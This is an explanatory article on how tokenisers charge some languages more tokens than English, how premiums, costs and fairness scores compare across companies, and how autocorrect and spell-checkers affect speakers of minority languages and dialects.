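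Fertility, the number of tokens per word, can't be used to compare languages fairly, because a word holds more meaning in some languages than in others. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a single word of Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". If a tokeniser split that word into seven tokens, its fertility would look very poor, but the English sentence also needs about seven tokens.

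Part of a language's premium can come from its texts being longer. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) found that French translations of English news articles had 18 per cent more characters than the originals. French would therefore have a premium of 1.18 even if a tokeniser used the same number of tokens per character in both languages. Mistral's tokeniser gives French a premium of 1.31, so it uses about 11 per cent more tokens per character in French than in English.

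### Premiums since 2023

Petrov and colleagues introduced the measure in 2023 and, as Serval recounts, found premiums of up to 15. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) calculated the effect on customers' bills. ChatGPT's tokeniser needed up to five times as many tokens for languages with their own script, such as Telugu and Georgian, so a Telugu speaker in Andhra Pradesh might pay five times what an English speaker in the United States paid for equivalent use.

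OpenAI has since replaced that tokeniser. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* gives premiums for ten tokenisers, including three generations of OpenAI's.

| Language | GPT-2 and GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 4.60 | 2.47 | 1.50 |
| Hindi | 7.51 | 4.83 | 1.59 |
| Bengali | 9.70 | 5.89 | 1.72 |
| Armenian | 10.04 | 10.02 | 1.80 |
| Shan | 19.09 | 15.33 | 8.10 |

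The second generation of tokenisers did not help Armenian, but the third helped it a great deal. Shan, a language of eastern Myanmar, also improved, but it still needs eight times as many tokens as English. Amharic needed 5.91 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o's tokeniser.

OpenAI's later models use the same tokeniser as GPT-4o, so these figures are still relevant. In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) tested this tokeniser on 25 languages of India, counting Kashmiri twice because it has two scripts. The premium is lower than with GPT-4's tokeniser for every language except Santali, which has its own script, Ol Chiki, and whose premium rose from 12.8 to 13.7.

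Premiums also differ widely between companies. Serval measured these on the translated news articles, using tokenisers from models in use in 2026.

| Language | OpenAI | Google (Gemma 3) | Mistral | DeepSeek | Alibaba (Qwen3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.31 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| Chinese | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.40 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 1.84 | 2.90 | 4.56 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.73 | 1.75 | 1.79 |
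| Tahitian | 2.08 | 2.22 | 2.27 | 2.36 | 2.34 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 14.32 | 6.46 | 6.27 |

Khmer's token premium over English is nearly six times as large on Mistral's tokeniser as on Google's. Tahitian uses Latin letters but still needs more than twice as many tokens as English on every tokeniser compared, partly because writers type its glottal stop as an apostrophe, which breaks words up. Yoruba may also have a high premium despite its Latin letters. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) reports a premium of 2.37 for Yoruba on GPT-4o's tokeniser, above Tamil's 2.09, in a set of 120 explanations of programming errors. The Yoruba text was machine-translated, though, and checked only for obvious faults.

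A premium compares two languages on one tokeniser, so it is a poor guide to which company is cheaper. Anthropic doesn't publish the tokeniser of its current Claude models, but it has a free service that counts tokens, which Serval used to measure a French premium of 1.45. That premium looks ordinary only because Claude's tokeniser splits English finely too. The English articles came to 84,000 tokens, against 52,000 to 54,000 on the other tokenisers, and the French ones to 122,000, against 71,000 on Mistral's. The price of a whole document is therefore a better basis for comparing companies than the price per token.

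### Premiums below one

In the table of ten tokenisers, multilingual BERT has suspiciously low premiums of 0.49 for Shan and 0.71 for Amharic. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* treats the Shan figure as a sign of efficiency, but BERT replaces words it cannot build with an unknown-token marker, which may explain the low figures.

The explanation for Amharic is fairly clear, because Pfeiffer and colleagues found that BERT's tokens could not build 86 per cent of a new Amharic vocabulary. A rough calculation leads to the same explanation for Shan. An average English sentence in FLORES-200 is about 130 bytes long, and BERT splits it into about 28 tokens of fewer than five characters each on average. Shan needs 3.94 times as many bytes for the same content, so its translation takes about 510 bytes, or 170 characters. A premium of 0.49 would mean about 14 tokens for the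 Shan, or 12 characters in each, so BERT has almost certainly erased most of the Shan text.

The same table gives Google's T5 a premium of 0.29 for Chinese. Most of the Chinese must be missing here as well, because Chinese characters normally take three bytes each and the paper's own breakdown of the vocabularies finds only ten three-byte characters of any kind in T5's. The paper instead suggests that T5's vocabulary must contain many Chinese characters.

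### A bill in three languages

According to Arimbur and colleagues, OpenAI's list price for GPT-5 on 5 November 2026 was $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Suppose a customer sends GPT-5 a request that would take 1,000 tokens in English and gets an answer that would take 500. The table applies the premiums for GPT-4o's tokeniser, 1.59 for Hindi and 8.10 for Shan, and assumes the answer is in the same language as the request.

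| | English | Hindi | Shan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the request | 1,000 | 1,590 | 8,100 |
| Cost of 1,000 requests | $1.25 | $1.99 | $10.13 |
| Cost of 1,000 answers | $5.00 | $7.95 | $40.50 |
| Total | $6.25 | $9.94 | $50.63 |

The Shan exchange costs about five cents, which one person with one question would hardly notice, but an organisation that answers questions all day would notice the expense. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a customer-support program handling 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o would cost about 56,600 rupees in English, 102,800 in Marathi and 283,600 in Odia. The same Odia service would cost about 5,100 rupees on a model from Sarvam, an Indian company that charges far less per token and has a tokeniser built for Indian languages. The choice of model can therefore affect the cost more than the premium for using a language other than English, although the comparison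 does not cover which model gives better answers.

Long conversations can widen the price gap between languages. Many programs resend the whole history at every turn, and Google doubles its input price for Gemini 3.1 Pro once a request passes 200,000 tokens. Serval simulated a conversation in which each turn added text that takes 5,000 tokens in English. The French version passed the threshold at turn 29 and the English version at turn 41. Between those turns, each French request cost 2.8 times as much as the English one, although French used only 1.41 times as many tokens. The simulation leaves out prompt caching, which stores repeated text at a discount and would shrink the difference.

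More tokens also fill the context window sooner, as Pramod's figures for a small model showed. When Ahia and colleagues tested ChatGPT in 2023, its window held 4,096 tokens, and most of the Telugu and Amharic news articles to be summarised left no room for even one worked example. Windows are now much larger, so this is a smaller problem.

Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, estimate that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the cost of training a model. This estimate is too high. Attention, one part of the computation, does grow with the square of the sequence length, but developers train on sequences of a fixed length, so twice as many tokens means roughly twice as much work.

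Charging by the character wouldn't solve the problem, since Petrov and colleagues found that the disparity remains. Longer sequences take more computing, so if a company charged everyone the same for the same content, its other customers would pay part of Shan speakers' bills. That might be fair, but it wouldn't reduce the computing required.

Some people can reduce their token counts by changing script. With GPT-4's tokeniser, text in South Asian languages typed in Latin letters took between a quarter and about half as many tokens as the same text in its own script. Arimbur and colleagues found that this saving had disappeared with GPT-4o's tokeniser for most of the twelve languages they tested. With Sarvam's newer tokeniser, text in Latin letters usually takes more tokens.

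### Do more tokens mean worse answers?

Lundin and colleagues compared tokens per word in 16 African languages with the share of multiple-choice questions that ten models answered correctly in five school or university subjects. In all 50 combinations of model and subject, models tended to score lower in languages with more tokens per word, though only 12 results remained statistically significant after a correction for running so many tests. In the steepest case, Llama 3.1 on microeconomics, each extra token per word was associated with a score 18.5 percentage points lower.

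As the researchers point out, this doesn't show that tokenisers cause the low scores. A language with little text on the web gets few vocabulary entries and little training data, and either could lower the score. Their results also hint that the number of tokens doesn't set a fixed limit on scores. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 come from the same base model and split words in the same way, but R1, which works through a problem before answering, averaged 67 per cent in the African languages, while V3 averaged only 54.

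To separate the effects of tokenisation from those of training data, researchers have to control one of them. Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, tested three explanations for why models do worse on languages like Turkish, which add many endings to a word, than on languages like English: that tokens don't line up with the meaningful parts of words, that the tokenisation is poor in general, and that the languages don't get comparable amounts of training data. They found no evidence for the first and some for the second. The gap shrank most when they equalised the training data and also adjusted for the byte premium, the number of bytes a language needs relative to English for the same content.

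Their result makes training data look like the main cause, at least for differences between types of language, but it doesn't rule out an effect from tokenisers. Meister (2026) reviews the evidence in *TokEval*, including work by Rust and colleagues, who replaced a multilingual tokeniser with one built for a single language and got better results in nearly all tasks and languages. The improvement was about as large as the effect of a language's share of the training data. Lesci and colleagues showed that giving a string one token instead of two can make a model up to 17 times more likely to produce it.

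The same review includes evidence that the number of tokens does not reliably predict quality. Ali and colleagues trained models that differed only in their tokenisers and found that the choice of tokeniser affected performance, but that neither fertility nor the premium reliably predicted which model would do better. Schmidt and colleagues found that using fewer tokens did not reliably improve English models. Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, tested whether adding worked examples to a prompt helped seven models sort news by topic in four Slavic languages. Llama 4 Maverick used the fewest tokens per Ukrainian word, about 2.2, but the examples lowered its scores in all four languages, by 8 points on average. Qwen3 32B used 3.6 tokens per word, and the examples raised its scores by 6 points.

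In Pfeiffer and colleagues' experiments, new vocabularies helped greatly when the old one lacked a language's letters, but hardly at all when it could spell the words out in pieces. Tokenisers probably lower the quality of answers in some languages, but a premium of 2 does not mean that the answers are half as good, or even that they are worse.

### Keeping vowel signs with their letters

One cause of high premiums is a rule applied before any merging. Most tokenisers first divide a text into chunks, roughly one per word, and no token can extend beyond its chunk. GPT-2's rule counted only letters as parts of words. In Hindi and many other Asian languages, most vowels inside a word are marks attached to a consonant, and Unicode doesn't class these marks as letters. The word हिन्दी ("Hindi") consists of three consonants, each followed by a mark, so the rule divides it into six chunks, and it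 takes at least six tokens however common it is in the training text.

*Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) compares released tokenisers on Nepali, which uses the same script. Every tokeniser with a letters-only rule needed at least 3.76 tokens per word. Qwen2.5's needed 6.57 despite having more than 150,000 entries, while GPT-4o's, which keeps the marks, needed 2.32. Keeping the marks does not guarantee a low count, since DeepSeek's tokeniser also keeps them and still needed 4.29, which the paper attributes to a lack of Nepali-script text in its training data. Fixing the rule would not disadvantage English speakers, because English has no such marks.

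### Sharing out the vocabulary

Giving each language its own tokeniser, built in the same way, doesn't equalise token counts. Arnett and colleagues built tokenisers for 97 languages, using the same method, amount of text and vocabulary size for each. The number of tokens needed for the same sentences still varied widely between languages. Larger vocabularies lowered the counts but didn't reduce the differences.

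Giving each language a vocabulary of a different size worked better. For each language, the researchers plotted how the token count fell as the vocabulary grew, and found the size that would bring it to a chosen target. When they built tokenisers of those sizes, the variance between languages fell by about 85 per cent. English is among the languages that need the fewest tokens at any given size, so in a shared vocabulary this method would move entries from English to languages like Khmer.

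The first entries added for a new language are the most valuable. Serval trained tokenisers of 50,000 entries on English and French proceedings of the European Parliament, changing only the share of French text. Raising that share from nothing to a quarter cut the French premium from about 1.82 to 1.17. Raising it again to three-quarters cut French tokens by only another 2.3 per cent and made English sequences 3.8 per cent longer. A language can therefore gain a lot from a modest share, though French and English have many letter sequences in common, whereas Amharic would start from nothing.

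Tokenisers that specialise in some languages need more tokens for others. Sarvam-1, an Indian tokeniser with only 68,000 entries, has a premium of 1.07 for Marathi, but it needs 17 per cent more tokens than GPT-4o's for the same English text. Its premium is also higher for smaller languages, at 7.4 for Urdu and 11.8 for Santali. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) notes that its focus on Indian scripts makes it less efficient for European languages and computer code. Serval's French prototype needs 13 per cent fewer tokens than Mistral's tokeniser for French news, but 38 per cent more for German and about twice as many for Chinese.

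### A tokeniser for 204 languages

A tokeniser published in November 2026 comes closest to lowering costs for nearly everyone. Its developers, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), describe it in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*. The developers gave 22 Indian languages a generous share of the training text, kept vowel signs with their letters, and then ran a second stage of merging that could join text across spaces. A common phrase such as *of the*, which takes at least two tokens on GPT-4o's tokeniser, can become one.

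The table gives the new tokeniser's token count divided by GPT-4o's for the same sentences, so a figure below 1 means the new tokeniser uses fewer tokens. Its smaller version has the same number of vocabulary entries as GPT-4o's tokeniser.

| Language | 200,019 entries | 524,288 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Santali | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Odia | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Hindi | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| English | 0.94 | 0.83 |
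| Spanish | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| French | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| Chinese | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| Russian | 1.15 | 0.97 |
| German | 1.21 | 1.04 |

At equal size, the new tokeniser needs fewer tokens than GPT-4o's for 161 of the 204 languages. German, Russian and Chinese speakers would pay more, but so would Tajik and Belarusian speakers, so not all the languages that lose out are already well supported. Multi-word tokens recovered what English lost to the Indian languages, but they help some languages much more than others. In a test on identical text, they cut the count by 14 per cent for Hindi but only 3 per cent for Marathi, where many of the short words that Hindi writes separately are attached to nouns and verbs. Languages that build long words, such as Finnish or Quechua, would presumably gain little either. Khmer, which doesn't put spaces between words, needed 15 per cent more tokens than on the developers'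 previous tokeniser at the same size.

The developers then tripled the share of training text for the languages that were still behind. With the vocabulary held at the same size, 33 more languages did better than with GPT-4o's tokeniser, but eight fell behind, including Finnish, Greek and Korean. English and the Indian languages also lost some of their gains. More than doubling the vocabulary left only German behind, but every added entry makes the model larger and gives it one more candidate to score each time it produces a token.

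Arimbur and colleagues have not yet trained a model with this tokeniser, so they have shown that it saves tokens but not that it improves a model's answers.

### Adding tokens to a finished model

Companies rarely want to retrain a large model just to change its vocabulary. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* tests a shortcut on Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta. The researchers added one token for each character missing from the vocabulary. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token, so each new token needs one. The simplest method, averaging the embeddings of the tokens that previously represented the character, worked best on average.

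They measured how much the model's internal representation of a sentence changed, on a scale where 1 means its direction stayed the same. Traditional Chinese scored 0.98 and Hindi 0.87, but Shan scored 0.76 and Amharic 0.62, so the method did worst on some of the languages that need it most. Averaging also ignores order. The Amharic letters ሉ (*lu*) and ቈ (*qwa*) consist of the same three bytes in different orders, so if a tokeniser had split both into single bytes, their new tokens would be identical.

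The study didn't test whether the model's answers got worse. The remedy doesn't disadvantage English speakers, since no English letters are missing, but the reduction in tokens is limited. At one token per character, the average Shan sentence would still take about 170 tokens, against 26 for the English on GPT-4o's tokeniser. Adding longer tokens well takes more than averaging. When Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's tokeniser in a simple way, the French premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43.

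### Models that read bytes

A model can also read text as bytes instead of using a learned vocabulary, as Google's ByT5 does. No text is lost and no language gets special treatment, but languages need different numbers of bytes for the same content. Arnett and colleagues quote byte premiums of 3.51 for Burmese, 3.64 for Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, and 3.94 for Shan.

Shan's premium would therefore fall from 8.10 to 3.94, but only because English sentences would lengthen by a larger factor than Shan ones. The average English sentence would grow from 26 tokens to about 130, and the average Shan sentence from about 210 to about 510.

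Newer designs group the bytes before the main model processes them. MYTE gives short codes to the meaningful parts of words, which requires a list of those parts for each language. MAGNET learns where to place the boundaries between groups, separately for each script. Arnett and colleagues report that both reduced the differences between languages.

### A score for fairness

Meister's TokEval is a set of tests for tokenisers, and it includes a single number for how unequally a tokeniser treats languages. This is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. Here *c* is the number of tokens a language needs per translated sentence, *n* is the number of languages, and *μ* is the average of all the *c* values:

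Gini = (sum of |*cᵢ* − *cⱼ*| over all pairs, counted both ways) ÷ (2*n*²*μ*)

A score of 0 means that every language needs the same number of tokens, and a score near 1 means extreme inequality. The premiums can replace *c* because dividing every count by the English one doesn't change the score. For English, Hindi and Shan on GPT-4o's tokeniser, the premiums are 1, 1.59 and 8.10. The differences between each pair are 0.59, 7.10 and 6.51, which add up to 14.20, or 28.40 when each pair is counted in both directions. The average premium is 3.56, so the score is 28.40 ÷ (2 × 9 × 3.56), or 0.44.

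| Tokeniser | English | Hindi | Shan | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1 | 7.51 | 19.09 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1.59 | 8.10 | 0.44 |

The Gini coefficient is the same for both tokenisers, although Hindi and Shan speakers are far better off with GPT-4o's. Hindi has almost caught up with English, while Shan is now further behind both in relative terms. Three languages are a crude test, and a score calculated across 200 would change more smoothly. But any Gini coefficient measures only relative differences, so doubling every language's token count would leave it unchanged.

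A tokeniser can get a better fairness score by losing text, just as it can get a better premium. TokEval separately tests whether the tokens can be turned back into exactly the original text, and a fairness score means little for a tokeniser that fails this test.

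## What harm does this do to the people who write these words?

Some of the harm is easy to quantify, because extra tokens cost money. People whose words and names software does not recognise also say it wastes their time, insults them, changes how they write and makes them look less competent. Some fear it is helping to kill their languages. The evidence for these claims ranges from controlled tests to personal testimony.

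| Claimed harm | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Extra work | People's own accounts, and research by a keyboard maker |
| Worse service | Tests of chatbots on varieties of English |
| Insult and exclusion | Interviews and personal accounts |
| Pressure to write differently | Experiments, mostly on suggested text and not on error marks |
| Being judged less competent | Experiments with real misspellings, not with correct words marked as errors |
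| Loss of a language | A plausible chain of causes, tested only in part |

### Extra work and worse answers

Keyboards often autocorrect in the wrong language. *Writing Across the World's Languages* (van Esch, Sarbar and colleagues, 2019), which describes how Google extended its phone keyboard, Gboard, to more than 900 language varieties, reports this problem all over the world. Speakers of Frisian and Limburgish in the Netherlands can type every letter they need on a Dutch keyboard, but the keyboard changes most of their words into Dutch or underlines them. Many Arabic speakers had the same complaint, because they write to friends in their local Arabic and their keyboards were set up for Modern Standard Arabic.

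Most people kept typing in their own language, undoing the wrong corrections by hand and adding words to the phone's personal dictionary. Others turned off autocorrect and prediction, which let them type faster than with autocorrect in the wrong language, but slower than someone with autocorrect in the right one. Some speakers of West African languages could not type their usual script at all, so they sent photos of handwritten notes. The Google researchers give no counts for these responses, and people who had already given up writing their language were probably less likely to be included in the research.

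Chatbots can also give worse help to people who write non-standard English. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They used a rule-based program to rewrite sample shopping questions in five varieties of English: Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean. They then made the questions less and less formal by removing capitals and punctuation and adding typing mistakes, which gave 720 versions in all. Rufus gave poorer answers to the dialect versions, and typing mistakes made the problem worse. For example, it gave the care instructions when asked "is this jacket machine washable?" but listed other jackets when asked "this here jacket machine washable?"

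The second question uses different grammar but no unusual words. The audit is therefore good evidence that a chatbot can serve speakers of some dialects less well, but weaker evidence about the effect of unknown words. The questions also came from a program, although native speakers had checked its output for every dialect except Singaporean English.

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked native speakers to rate how OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 answered real letters, posts and text messages in ten varieties of English. For the eight less prestigious varieties, including Jamaican, Kenyan and Scottish English, the raters judged the models' understanding of the message 9 per cent worse than for standard American and British English, and their answers 15 per cent more condescending and 25 per cent more demeaning. Both models are now several generations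 old, and current ones may do better.

### "It wasn't built for us"

Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Mimic People?*, interviewed 13 Black Americans who already used tools such as autocorrect, Grammarly and ChatGPT. Each participant then spent three minutes typing gossip in Google Docs as if texting a best friend, without correcting any mistakes, and afterwards talked through the marks Google Docs had made. The interviewer pasted the story into ChatGPT, asked it to add ten sentences in the same tone and vernacular, and discussed the result with the participant.

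Participants complained about names and about expressions from African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. One man said software marks his middle name as a misspelling. Others had noticed red lines under names common among Black people, but rarely under names they associated with white people. One woman expected a checker to suggest *flake* for *fleek*, as in *on fleek*, which means "exactly right". She said software misses such expressions "because it wasn't built for us", and several others said much the same.

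Some speakers minded the corrections more than others. One graduate student called it "a little inconvenient" to go back and restore her slang. Another said she hated the red line and that it made her self-conscious about words she knew she had spelled correctly, including her own name. A third said the corrections made Black people feel that they "don't use proper English". The speakers still used the dialect, and generally treated the corrections as a fault in the software.

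The same group valued these tools at work, and many used them to make emails to colleagues and business contacts sound more professional. One participant's parents, who speak English as a second language, dictate their messages and use the underlines to spot words the phone has got wrong. Another said people turn to Grammarly to sound "a little bit more intelligent" and end up sounding "like a Caucasian person". This help is useful because other people penalise the dialect. Harvey and colleagues cite research showing that its speakers earn less and face discrimination in housing, and that students who write with its grammar lose more marks for errors in standardised tests.

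A checker that knew more of the dialect would address some of these complaints, but participants disagreed about software that writes in it. One gave ChatGPT's continuation of her story an "A for effort". Another found it "almost disrespectful" and compared its slang to films from the 1970s. Two others wanted the tools to use more Black American language. The ratings collected by Fleisig and colleagues partly support the sceptics. Raters found that GPT-4 imitated the writer's dialect with more warmth and better understanding than GPT-3.5, but they also found 18 per cent more stereotyping in its answers.

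In *Autocorrect Is Not Your Mother*, the Indonesian writer Khairani Barokka describes ending an email to her family about her newly granted PhD with *hore*, Indonesian for "hurray". Her email program changed it to *horse*. She found this annoying but funny. On reflection she also welcomed it, because she doesn't want large companies to know everything about how her community speaks.

The interviews show how some people react, but not how common each reaction is. Basoah and colleagues recruited partly through the lead researcher's social media accounts and group chats. All but one of the participants were under 35, ten had at least a bachelor's degree, and several were studying computing. The interviewers also asked them to describe Black American culture before asking how well the tools fitted it, which may have encouraged them to connect the two. In the British survey on names, few of the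 people affected called the technology racist.

### Do suggestions change what people write?

Some of Basoah's participants worried that software would make everyone write alike. Experiments show that software can make people write more alike within a single session, at least when it suggests words instead of marking them as errors.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and drafted an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 65 of them to write with suggestions from GPT-4o, which appeared in grey after the cursor and which they could accept with one key. In this group, Indians accepted 25 per cent of the suggestions in an average task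 and Americans 19 per cent. Suggested text made up about half of the Indians' essays and about two-fifths of the Americans'.

The researchers measured how similar the two groups' essays were, then trained a program to guess which country a writer came from. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

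| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian and American essays | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Correct guesses, all four pieces | 90.6% | 83.5% | 0.71 |
| Correct guesses, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% | 3.56 |

The last figure looks enormous because it compares repeated runs of the guessing program, which vary little, rather than individual people. An accuracy of 60 per cent is still poor, since always answering "Indian" would have been right 55 per cent of the time (36 of the 65 people with suggestions were Indian).

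The evidence that Indians in particular moved towards American habits is weaker. Suggestions moved Indian essays towards unaided American ones (an effect size of 0.22), but they also moved American essays towards unaided Indian ones (0.12). The tests count every pair of essays as a separate observation, so 53 unaided writers yield 2,784 pairs. This makes the results look more certain than so few writers can justify.

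The suggestions visibly changed some of the content. Indian writers without suggestions described Diwali with prayers to the goddess Laxmi, while those with suggestions wrote more about family gatherings and warmth. GPT-4o's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi. No Indian chose sushi without suggestions, but it appeared in three essays written with them.

Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the suggestions had corrected Indian writers' grammar, and found that this did not explain the convergence. They checked the grammar with a free program called LanguageTool, but first had to switch off its spell-checker because it marked Indian names as errors.

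AI drafts can make people's emails either more or less apologetic and indirect. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write to a supervisor in their own language, once unaided and twice with an AI draft they could edit. One draft was direct and the other was indirect and apologetic. The researchers counted apologies, softened requests and similar markers per 100 words. Unaided, the Japanese writers used more of these than the Americans. The direct draft reduced the Japanese writers' count by 3.70, while the apologetic one changed it by only 0.23. The apologetic draft raised the Americans' count by 4.90, while the direct one changed it by 0.53.

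People edited so little that, on average, at least 85 per cent of the words in each final email came from the draft. The email took on the draft's style whatever the writer's own style was, so drafts that clashed with a writer's habits were almost bound to cause the larger shifts. The researchers had also picked the pairs of drafts that differed most and left out the 50 Americans who didn't ask for both drafts, so ordinary drafts would probably have a smaller effect in a typical office.

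Neither experiment tested error marks. People may respond differently when software marks a word they have written as wrong than when it suggests words they have not yet chosen. Both experiments also involved English or Japanese, which software supports well.

### Do people obey a wrong mark?

An older experiment did test the effect of incorrect error marks. Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, and his colleagues asked 65 students at an American university to correct a business letter in Word 2003, some with its spelling and grammar checking on and some with it off. The letter contained errors that Word marked, errors that it missed, and correct passages that it marked as errors. The researchers grouped the students as stronger or weaker by their scores on the verbal part of university admission tests.

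When Word was right, it helped the weaker students catch up with the stronger ones. When it marked correct text, both groups did worse with checking on than off because they changed what it had marked, and verbal ability made no significant difference. The stronger students also overlooked more of the unmarked errors when checking was on. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that, among the 33 undergraduates, the average number of errors with checking on rose from 5 to 16 for the stronger students and from 12.3 to 17 for the weaker ones. These totals don't show how spell-checkers affect writing in general, because the researchers deliberately filled the letter with cases that Word got wrong.

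Good writers obeyed the red line too in this experiment, which suggests that the problem is wider than people who worry about minority languages often assume. They tend to expect that only unconfident writers will obey it. But the students were correcting someone else's letter and could not be sure what its author had meant, whereas a woman typing her own surname knows that it is right. Writers of Wolof who went to school in French are in a weaker position than she is, because they may know a word well and still be unsure how to spell it.

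### Judged by the spelling

Basoah's participants also feared that readers would think less of them, and readers do judge people by their spelling. In one experiment, participants thought less of both an essay and its author when the essay contained misspellings that a checker would normally catch, and they were most likely to blame the writer, not the software. Witchel and Jones found in *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties* that readers' trust in the writer of a short message fell with each mistake.

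Both studies concern real misspellings. Readers might judge a writer as harshly for a correct name if their own software also underlines it in red, but neither study tested this. Autocorrect is a more likely cause of this harm because it puts a real error into the message. Barokka's family knew that she had not meant to call them a horse, but an employer might not guess that a strange word in an application came from the phone. Dyal-Chand's concern about recruiters is also untested.

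### Which language to text in

People who speak two languages can avoid a keyboard that handles one of them badly by writing in the other. Derek Lackaff and William Moner looked for signs of this in an online survey of 617 users of Irish, using questions adapted from an earlier study of Frisian teenagers. Lackaff describes the results in Rising Voices' *Local Language / Global Network*.

Respondents complained that English autocorrect marked all their Irish as misspelled or changed it into English, so they had to type letter by letter. Less fluent writers also faced public criticism of their Irish from people they called "grammar snobs". Many fluent speakers sent English messages to friends and relatives they spoke Irish with in person and on the phone. Lackaff concludes that the keyboard itself can push people towards the majority language.

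They also gave reasons unrelated to software. Far more people would understand a post in English, and some respondents feared that posting in Irish would exclude or offend people who couldn't read it. Many thought that Irish would look "unusual" in their friends' feeds. The survey relied on people's accounts and did not change anyone's keyboard, so it can't separate the effect of autocorrect from that of the audience. Some respondents also seem not to have looked hard for a solution, since few mentioned using the free or inexpensive keyboards that already supported Irish well.

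Research on texting in four multilingual communities explains people's choice of language by their existing habits of speech and literacy, not by their keyboards. It covered speakers of Maguindanaon in the Philippines, Sebuyau in Malaysia, and Mamaindê and Marubo in Brazil. Communities differed in whether members texted each other in their own language, the majority language or both, and their choice matched either how they already spoke or how they already wrote. If this explanation is right, people who treat texting as a kind of writing, and who learned to write only in the majority language, would probably text in that language even on a perfect keyboard. The framework is preliminary, and most of the data came from Maguindanaon.

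The two studies are consistent if software has the most influence on people who could write in either language. Irish speakers can assume that everyone they know reads English, so a little extra effort may be enough to make them switch to English. Someone whose grandmother reads only Frisian or Kanuri has a better reason to keep writing in that language, and most people in Google's research did.

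### Could software speed the loss of a language?

*Open-Source FUTO Keyboard Layouts and Predictive Text for a Few Endangered Languages* (2026), which cites the Irish survey, suggests that the extra effort of typing a minority language may favour the majority one. The stronger claim is that this effort helps a language die, and it depends on several steps:

1. A keyboard or checker built for the majority language marks or replaces most words of the minority language.
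2. Writers who are unsure of their spelling take the marks as evidence that they write the language badly.
3. To avoid the effort or the embarrassment, they write in the majority language.
4. Their friends see the minority language less often and come to find it odd in writing, so they use it less too.
5. The smaller amount of text makes it harder to build good tools, and the marks continue.

The evidence for the first step is strong. Accounts like those of Basoah's participants support the second, as do Galletta's students, who trusted wrong marks in English. Irish speakers described the third and fourth steps, but they also gave other reasons for choosing English. The fifth is plausible because word lists and language models both depend on text. Even evidence for every step would not show that each leads to the next, or how much they add to the effects of schools, jobs and migration, which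 were pushing people towards majority languages long before phones existed.

The wider trend also gives some reason for doubt. According to van Esch and colleagues, chat and social media have led people to write many languages that they previously only spoke, and earlier surveys of the web found text in more than 2,000 language varieties. This growth happened while most keyboards supported only about 100. Better software might have sped it up, but bad autocorrect did not stop it.

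Many speakers of small languages ask for more spell-checking. The Digital Language Diversity Project, which studied regional languages in Europe, listed the lack of suitable keyboards and spell-checkers among the main obstacles to using these languages online. A good Irish checker would let the less fluent respondents in Lackaff's survey find their mistakes before the "grammar snobs" did. A shared spelling also helps learners. Blázquez-Carretero and Woore (2021), in *Can a 'pedagogical' spellchecker improve spelling accuracy in L2 Spanish?*, point out that misspelled words make a text harder to read, and that people who have to think about spelling have less attention for what they want to say.

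It is less clear that people learn to spell from checkers. For *Differences in Individual Metacognitive Awareness Make Cognitive Offloading Tools a Double-Edged Sword*, Wei and Nishimoto (2026) gave 88 people a spelling test, let them review their errors and tested them again. Everyday users of spell-checkers who had noticed and corrected few of their errors made the most mistakes, averaging 7.7 against 1.7 in the comparison group. But the researchers did not assign anyone to use a checker, and poor spellers may rely on them more.

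People can want spell-checkers and still complain about them, because most of the complaints concern software built for another language or dialect. A Frisian speaker can reasonably object when a Dutch spell-checker underlines Frisian words in red, and also want a Frisian spell-checker. The new checker could still make the second step worse for people whose dialect its word list leaves out, as the Quechua checker may do for those who learned the Academy's spelling.

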